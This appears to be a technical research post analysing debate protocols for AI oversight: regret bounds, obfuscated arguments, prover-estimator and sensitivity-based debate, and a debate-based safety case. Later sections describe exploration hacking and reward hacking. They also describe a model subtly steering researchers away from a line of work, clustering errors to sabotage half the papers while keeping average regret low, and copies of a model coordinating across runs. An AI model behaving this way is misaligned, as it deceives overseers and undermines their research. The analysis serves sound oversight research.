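Real judges are often wrong more than 3% of the time. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments. They were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Combining several people's answers, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. These figures are low partly because the study was designed so that about half the participants started with a false belief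 about the topic. The best language model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 96% of the time after a debate when it did not start with a false belief. Even if only 4% of verdicts are wrong and $d=1$, the $16kd$ bound allows mistakes in about 65% of rounds.

Random errors do much less damage than the theorem allows for. If the judge randomly overlooked the faulty function one time in ten, pointing to it three times would fail only once in a thousand. But trained debaters may well learn which arguments mislead the judge, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes this as the default outcome unless designers restrict the players.

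Hidden answers can't fully explain this fragility. Bar Oz and colleagues show that a learner who sees the right answers and receives explanations can also fail to achieve low regret when the teacher errs, even if the error-free dimension is finite. They leave open which problems allow low regret despite a fallible teacher.

### Computation and the set of arguments

The debate learning dimension counts mistakes but not the computation needed to avoid them. To choose its next move, the optimal algorithm considers every answer and transcript, and every tree that could follow. If each debater makes one 1,000-bit argument, the first node alone has $2^{2001}$ branches. The debaters also need to know the class of possible judges, and nobody has such a list for people or neural networks.

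A large set of arguments can also make the dimension enormous. If exactly one of $2^{1000}$ arguments could persuade the judge that a program is unsafe, the dimension would be $2^{998}$. Sampling 20 candidates from a base model would reduce it to 5, provided the persuasive argument was among them. The judge's verdicts can't confirm that it was, because the judge also says "safe" when nobody has found the fault.

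### Whether debaters would cooperate

Lechner and colleagues suggest that training cooperating agents may be a promising alternative to training opponents. Their cooperating debaters both aim to minimise mistakes, but the number of mistakes is never revealed, so it can't serve as a training reward. Rewarding both debaters whenever the judge accepts their answer would encourage them to find answers the judge accepts rather than to minimise mistakes.

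A partly shared reward is one compromise. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, lets the critic agree or disagree with the proposer. For future training, it describes a reward under which the two compete when they disagree, neither scores when they agree on a right answer, and both lose when they agree on a wrong one. To apply that penalty, someone still has to recognise that the answer is wrong. A commenter objected that this isn't adversarial debate and that research on oversight should test the adversarial setting.

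Their experiments also show how much a judge's performance can depend on an honest critic. With one pair of Qwen models, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which probably explains part of the drop.

Cooperation between models can also leave the judge almost nothing to decide. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two models that disagreed about an expert-level question either defended their answers or tried to resolve the disagreement together. In each of the 620 cases, one model started with the right answer. Weak judges were right 62.1% of the time after cooperation and 49.2% after debate.

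The cooperating models agreed in about 98% of cases, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. Accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on the models. Always siding with the more accurate model of each pair would have done slightly better, at 64.6%. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are basically honest, and warn that the models can agree on a false answer. The models also weren't trained to cooperate, so the experiment doesn't test whether they would stay honest if trained against a judge who accepts nearly everything they agree on.

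## Whether low regret in a debate gives correct answers

Regret minimisation helps with AI safety only if it leads debaters to give correct answers. The argument that it does has three premises:

1. Training brings both debaters' average regret close to zero.
2. When both debaters have low regret in a zero-sum game, their average strategies are close to an equilibrium.
3. In an equilibrium, the debaters' answers are correct.

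Low regret provably leads to an equilibrium, and whether training achieves low regret depends on the algorithm and the set of arguments. But the theory of regret does not connect an equilibrium with the truth. If a judge always sided with the longer answer, debaters with no regret would give long answers. The connection has to come from the rules of the debate and the judge. For example, Lechner and colleagues' bound on mistakes depends on their assumption that Alice can successfully defend the true answer to each question and no other.

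### Flaws that neither debater can find

In recursive debate, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and Bob picks one that he thinks is false. She then splits that one, and so on until a judge can check what remains. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that debaters would want to do this because an argument short enough for an AI to check can be far too long to write out in a form that a person could check.

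Suppose Alice says that a 2,048-bit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes that neither debater can find. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows this is false, because the Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. But he doesn't know which range contains the factor, so he guesses, with a one in ten chance of being right. Alice then divides that range into ten, and he has to guess again. The smaller factor has about $10^{308}$ possible values, so his chance of finding it is about $10^{-308}$.

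In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem. They had tested debate with human debaters and judges and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

Low regret does not guarantee correct answers here. Suppose each round uses a new number of this kind. Alice says "prime" and wins practically every time, so she has no regret. Bob loses practically every time, but no feasible policy would do better, so he has no regret against feasible policies either. They are in equilibrium among feasible policies, and every answer is wrong. Bob's average regret against a policy that factors each number is nearly 1. Lechner and colleagues' bound uses this larger regret, so it still holds, but no feasible training could reduce it.

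### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that Bob doesn't have to locate the flaw. Alice, the prover, gives a yes-or-no answer, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the true answer is yes. Each level of the debate then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into $q$ subclaims.
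2. Bob gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. The protocol draws one combination from Bob's distribution and works out whether the current claim would then be true. Alice gains if the result differs from his earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim.

At the last level, a human's judgement replaces the random draw. Alice also receives a small reward at the start if a draw from Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

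In the example, Bob runs the Miller–Rabin test and gives "prime" a probability of 0. When Alice presents her ten ranges, he says that exactly one of her ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then has a probability of 0.9, and the chance that all ten are true is still 0, so his estimates are consistent. (Ten independent estimates of 0.9 would not be, because they would give her main claim a probability of 35%.)

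Alice now has to say where Bob is wrong. Suppose she picks a range and says 0.9 is too low. If a judge could check that range directly, she would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 one time in ten, so she would gain nothing on average. Bob can do the same at every level, so her lie gains her nothing.

Now suppose the number really is prime and Bob gives the same estimates. Alice knows they are all too low, but after $d$ levels his estimate for the remaining range is $1-10^{-d}$, so she gains only $10^{-d}$ when the judge confirms her claim. With ten levels, Alice scores one ten-billionth of a point more for the truth than she did for the lie, which is far too little to train on.

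The gain is so small because one false subclaim in ten is enough to change the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. If the conclusion needs all $q$ subclaims to be true, $\rho$ is $q$. If it rests on many pieces of evidence, most of which point the same way, $\rho$ can be much smaller. (The 2025 preprint by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras defined stability differently, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three new co-authors found and fixed it.)

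They prove two results about Alice's average payoff, writing $G$ for $\rho^{-(d+1)}$:

- If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is $\rho$-stable, honesty earns her at least $G$, whatever Bob does.
- If she answers only a share $1-\gamma$ of questions correctly, some Bob can hold her to $(1-\gamma)G+\eta$, even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated. Bob can make $\eta$ smaller by using more computation.

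Bob's strategy in the second result depends on Alice's, so the equilibrium is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then replies to it. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always learns against something close to a best reply.

Suppose that neither player can gain more than $\alpha$ by switching to another policy. Alice must then earn at least $G-\alpha$, or she would switch to honesty. She can earn at most $(1-\gamma)G+\eta+\alpha$, or Bob would switch to the estimator that holds her down. Together these give

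$$\gamma\le\frac{2\alpha+\eta}{G}.$$

If $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are each at most $\varepsilon G$, the error rate $\gamma$ is at most $3\varepsilon$. The theorem gives a bound of $5\varepsilon$ because it also allows for a few questions that lack a stable argument.

Under these rules, equilibrium answers are mostly correct, but play has to be extremely close to equilibrium to guarantee this. With $\rho=4$ and three levels, $G$ is 1/256. To guarantee 95% accuracy, $\varepsilon$ must be 0.01 and $\alpha$ less than 0.00004. If each player had $2^{1000}$ policies, Hedge would need about $9\times10^{11}$ rounds to bring average regret that low. With ten levels, it would need about $2\times10^{20}$ rounds.

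Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that Alice's average payoff shows whether training has worked, because it falls below a known threshold when the answers are not correct. This holds only if Bob's strategy is close to a best reply, since Alice can also get a high payoff by lying to a badly trained Bob.

Beth Barnes, who co-wrote the original post on obfuscated arguments, objected that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in that post. She was commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving. She wrote that the hard part was to accept the honest arguments among those that might be obfuscated, since nobody doubted that a judge could stay safe by ignoring them all. The newer definition of stability doesn't remove this objection, because a proof that needs all of its 1,000 steps still has $\rho=1{,}000$. Geoffrey Irving added in the same discussion that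 Bob has to know what Alice knows. If she is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to make arguments that he can't defend against.

### How online learning constructs the estimator

Bob needs estimates that a dishonest Alice can't tell apart from the truth in order to keep her payoff low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues run a regret-minimising algorithm inside their proof that he has such estimates.

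Write $g$ for the true answers and $h$ for Bob's estimates. A test is any small computation that can call Alice's model, and that takes a question, a set of answers to its subclaims and Bob's probabilities, and returns a score between −1 and 1. The test's advantage is the difference between its average score on the true answers and on answers drawn from $h$. If every test has an advantage below $\delta$, Alice can't reliably profit from Bob's errors. The construction has four steps:

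1. Start with an $h$ that gives every combination of answers the same probability.
2. Look for a test whose advantage is at least $\delta$. If there is none, stop.
3. Raise the probability of the answers that the test shows to be too rare under $h$, and lower the probability of those it shows to be too common.
4. Adjust the results so that they are probabilities again, and return to step 2.

In the example with ten ranges, Bob's estimate for each subclaim starts at 0.5. The test "is this subclaim true?" scores 0.9 on average on the true answers and 0.5 on Bob's estimates, so the estimates rise until they are close to 0.9. A test that could identify the range containing the factor would then lower the estimate for that range, but Alice can't compute such a test, so the procedure stops.

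This is online gradient descent, a no-regret algorithm for choosing points in a convex set. Here each point is a complete estimator, and the loss $\ell_t(h)$ is the advantage, ignoring its sign, of the test found in step $t$. The standard regret bound gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\ell_t(h_t)-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\ell_t(g)\le3\sqrt{\frac{2^q}{T}} .$$

The truth has no loss on any test, so the second sum is zero. Every $h_t$ before the procedure stops has a loss of at least $\delta$, so the left side is at least $\delta$. Therefore $T$ can't exceed $9\cdot2^q/\delta^2$. With six subclaims and $\delta=0.1$, the procedure stops within 57,600 steps.

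The estimator has a probability for every possible question, but Bob doesn't have to store them. When a question comes up, he can start from equal probabilities and replay the $T$ corrections for that question alone, just as a debater can compute a single Hedge weight from a record of past moves. He makes on the order of $2^{2q}/\delta^2$ calls to Alice's model.

For the whole debate, the bound is of order $q2^{3q}nd^2/\eta^2$ calls, where $n$ is the length of the question in bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as comparable to Alice's effort because they treat $q$ as a constant, but the constants are large. With six subclaims, three levels, a 1,000-bit question and $\eta=0.00004$, the bound is about $10^{19}$ calls, whereas the full tree of subclaims has only 216 leaves. Because $\eta$ has to shrink as $G$ grows, the bound grows as $\rho^{2d}$, while the number of leaves grows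 as $q^d$. Bob's method can therefore take less computation than checking every leaf only if $q$ is larger than $\rho^2$ and the tree is deep.

*Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes a more basic difficulty: the proof that a suitable estimator exists depends on an exponential-time algorithm. The exponential-time step is calculating a test's advantage, which requires the true answers to Alice's subclaims. The procedure needs this calculation to find a test that still works and to decide which way to correct $h$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that "our online gradient descent algorithm cannot be run".

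Neither the gradient update nor the finished estimator has this problem. Once someone has fixed the list of tests and directions, Bob can use it without knowing any true answers. The factor of $2^q$ is a separate problem, which comes from giving a probability to every combination of $q$ answers. The proof therefore shows that a fairly small estimator exists but gives no feasible way to find it. UK AISI thinks that exponential time is probably necessary, and asks for a proof, a counterexample or natural assumptions under which a polynomial-time method would work.

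### An attempt to train a prover and an estimator

Ordinary training might still find a good estimator. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested this on QuALITY, the dataset that Chen and colleagues used. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of the billion-parameter language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 judged the final subclaims in place of the human, by majority vote over several checks.

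Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates about each sampled claim. The estimator learned every iteration by minimising its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the verdict. The prover learned every fifth iteration by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from its original policy.

Neither the estimator nor the prover clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and its Brier score fluctuated without a steady trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its policy hardly changed. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the larger one took four days to train for 120 iterations. In a sample transcript, the subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support, and the estimates stayed near 0.5.

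Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural and not merely a result of the experiment's small scale. This is hard to accept, because they also list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates as likely causes. The prover updated only once every five iterations, or about 20 times in the main experiment. A prover that barely changes can't approach an equilibrium, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether equilibrium answers are correct. It also included no deliberately obfuscated arguments.

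The result is still partly discouraging, because the estimator didn't learn to estimate the subclaims' probabilities even when it trained on verdicts about the subclaims themselves, which the real protocol provides only at the last level. But in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a stronger model on a simpler debate, and gradient training did make the debater's answers more accurate.

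### A protocol in which honesty doesn't depend on the opponent

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, propose a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob no longer estimates probabilities:

1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. Her answers must imply the claim under a rule that everyone has agreed on, such as a majority vote.
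2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above a limit $\rho$, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.
4. After $d$ levels, a human judges the remaining subclaim. Alice wins if her answer agrees with the human's.

Suppose both sides agree that a drug works if more than half of 60 published studies are sound and support it. Alice says that 40 specific studies meet that standard. If the drug doesn't work, at most 30 do, so at least 10 of her 40 claims must be false. Even if Bob doesn't know which ones, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false claim at random.

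The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity. A set of answers is a sensitive block if changing all of them would change the conclusion. Bob gives each answer $i$ a weight $t_i\ge0$, choosing the weights with the smallest sum such that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1. That sum is the sensitivity, and he picks answer $i$ with probability $t_i$ divided by the sum. In the drug example, every sensitive block contains at least 10 of the 40 supporting studies, so a weight of 1/10 on each of the 40 is enough, and the sum is 4.

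If Alice had said that 50 out of 99 studies supported the drug, one error would change the conclusion. Each of the 50 would need a weight of 1, so the sensitivity would be 50, and Bob would have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding a single false study. With a sensitivity limit of 4, Alice would lose immediately, even if she were right. She would also lose immediately if she argued that a number is prime by dividing the possible factors into ten ranges, since that argument has a sensitivity of 10. The limit may therefore exclude many useful arguments. UK AISI expects most real arguments to contain at least one unstable point, such as the initial restatement of the problem.

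If Alice's opening answer is wrong, the set of her wrong answers at the first level is a sensitive block, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$. The same is true at each level below, so over $d$ levels he catches her with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. With $\rho=4$ and three levels, this is 1 in 64, and 191 debates on the same question give him a 95% chance of catching her at least once. By comparison, the full tree would have 216,000 leaves if every claim had 60 subclaims.

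Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better. Suppose every step of an argument has sensitivity at least $\rho$, all the questions at the leaves are different, and the only way to learn a human's judgement is to ask for it. Then a checker whose error rate is at most $\varepsilon$ needs at least $(1-2\varepsilon)\rho^d$ judgements, even with help from an honest Bob. For the same example and a 5% error rate, the minimum is 58 judgements, compared with 191. They show that however the checker chooses its questions, there is some set of leaves where false answers would change the conclusion, and each question has at most a $\rho^{-d}$ chance of being in that set. Alice can put all her false answers there.

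This protocol removes the exponential-time step, because Bob's strategy is an explicit calculation that doesn't depend on Alice's. Its guarantee also holds for each wrong answer separately. In prover-estimator debate, the guarantee is an average over questions, so Alice could be wrong every time on a rare type of question.

The guarantee is still relative to the agreed rule and the human's judgements. If most of the studies share an error that human judges can't see, honest debaters will agree on a false conclusion.

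### What a dominant strategy changes for a learner

Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both players, which usually means that it does at least as well as any other strategy against every opponent. Honesty is dominant for Alice if she can find a stable argument and answer every subclaim, because she then wins every debate. It isn't quite dominant for Bob in a single debate. If Alice always put her false answers in the first ten studies, he would do better by always checking those than by picking studies at random. Picking at random guarantees him a minimum payoff whatever Alice does, and if he repeats it often enough, he almost always wins when she is wrong.

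This makes training easier because Bob doesn't have to learn. A designer can program his strategy and train only Alice against it. Because Bob's strategy is fixed, the two can't keep adjusting to each other in cycles. Alice then learns from random examples, and Hazan and Koren showed that an optimisation oracle is exponentially more useful in that setting than against an opponent who adapts.

Alice still has to find the honest argument, which takes millions of samples if the base model produces it only once in a million. Because honesty is dominant, the argument is guaranteed to win once she makes it, but this doesn't make her any more likely to try it.

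The difference in reward between honesty and lying can also be small. With $\rho=4$ and three levels, an Alice who lies about every question may win 63 debates out of 64. Her average regret for not being honest is about 0.016, which would normally count as very low. Her average regret has to be below $0.05/64$, or about 0.0008, to limit false answers to 5% of questions. With $2^{1000}$ policies, one of them honest, Hedge's bound falls to that level after about 570 million rounds.

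Repeating the debate increases the penalty for lying. Suppose each round consists of 191 debates on the same question and Alice wins only if she survives them all. A lie then lowers her average payoff by at least 0.95, and Hedge needs only about 153,000 rounds, or 29 million debates in total.

However, this rule needs a nearly perfect judge. If the human wrongly rejects 5% of true subclaims at random, an honest Alice wins all 191 debates less than once in 10,000 attempts. The protocol would instead have to compare how often she loses. If the human also wrongly accepts 5% of false subclaims, Alice loses 5% of debates when she is honest and may lose only 6.4% when she lies. Telling these two rates apart with 95% reliability takes about 2,900 debates per question.

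### Regret after deployment

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows where guarantees like these would fit in an argument that a particular AI system is safe. The system is a research agent working inside an AI company. It runs in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, sends out something like a research paper, and is then reset. The argument has four main claims:

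1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In such an equilibrium, the agent's error rate is low.
3. Further training during deployment keeps the error rate low.
4. At that error rate, the agent can't cause unacceptable harm.

The equilibrium in the first claim is between whole policies, so neither debater can do much better with any other setting of its weights. The proposed evidence is that training progress has levelled off, which shows at most a local equilibrium. To argue that the equilibrium is global, the safety case sketch cites polynomial-time algorithms for tabular Stackelberg games, but acknowledges that debate isn't tabular.

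It identifies the main danger as exploration hacking, in which a model avoids high-reward strategies so that training won't reinforce them. Suppose Bob knows an objection that would expose Alice's false answers but never raises it. Training can only reinforce replies that he samples, so the objection stays unused, and his regret against the replies he has tried can fall to zero. Hedge's guarantee doesn't cover this case because Hedge itself sets the probability of every action, whereas here the model's behaviour determines what it tries.

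The sketch requires evidence that the model isn't missing out on high rewards in this way, but according to the sketch, nobody yet knows how to get that evidence reliably. One suggestion is to sample many replies from a trusted model and see whether any would have done better. Another is to freeze Alice, train Bob further and see whether her reward falls.

Even a model that explores fully may have many equally good answers to choose from. Pfau's talk on the UK institute's research plans, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, describes a model whose answers all look reasonable but consistently steer researchers away from one line of work. Such a model could have no regret, because no other answers would have scored higher. Training it to choose at random among the best answers would remove the bias, but Pfau considers this intractable with so many possible actions in natural language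 and code.

During deployment, the agent's actions continue to go through debate, and the developer retrains it after every $k$ decisions. If no single decision can do more than $D$ units of harm, the agent's total shortfall over $T$ decisions, compared with an aligned system, is of order

$$Dk\sqrt T+D\varepsilon'T,$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is the error rate that remains in equilibrium. The first term reflects the delay before retraining corrects new errors. Its average per decision goes to zero, but the average of the second term stays at $D\varepsilon'$ forever. With $k=100$ and an error rate of 0.1%, and ignoring constants, the first term is larger until the agent has made ten billion decisions.

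A low average can also hide serious failures. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 decisions in each of 1,000 runs, and its average regret is 0.001. If every wrong decision loses a debate that a right one would have won, the error rate is 0.1%, and the agent makes 10,000 wrong decisions in total. (If debate caught only one wrong decision in 64, the same regret would allow 640,000.)

Suppose also that it takes 20 wrong decisions within one run to sabotage a paper. Each run has 10 on average, so if the errors occur independently, only three or four of the thousand runs have 20 or more. But a model could instead make 20 errors in each of 500 runs and none in the others, which would sabotage half the papers with the same average regret. A harmless slip and deliberate sabotage also add equally to regret if each loses one debate.

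The safety case sketch proposes resetting the datacentre after each run to prevent such clustering, and using a paper only if a separately trained checker finds it true in several debates. It acknowledges that copies of the same model might still coordinate across runs. It limits its argument to settings where a few errors can't do serious harm. Where a single error could be catastrophic, retraining afterwards would be too late, and the developer would need other evidence that the model behaves in deployment as it did in training.
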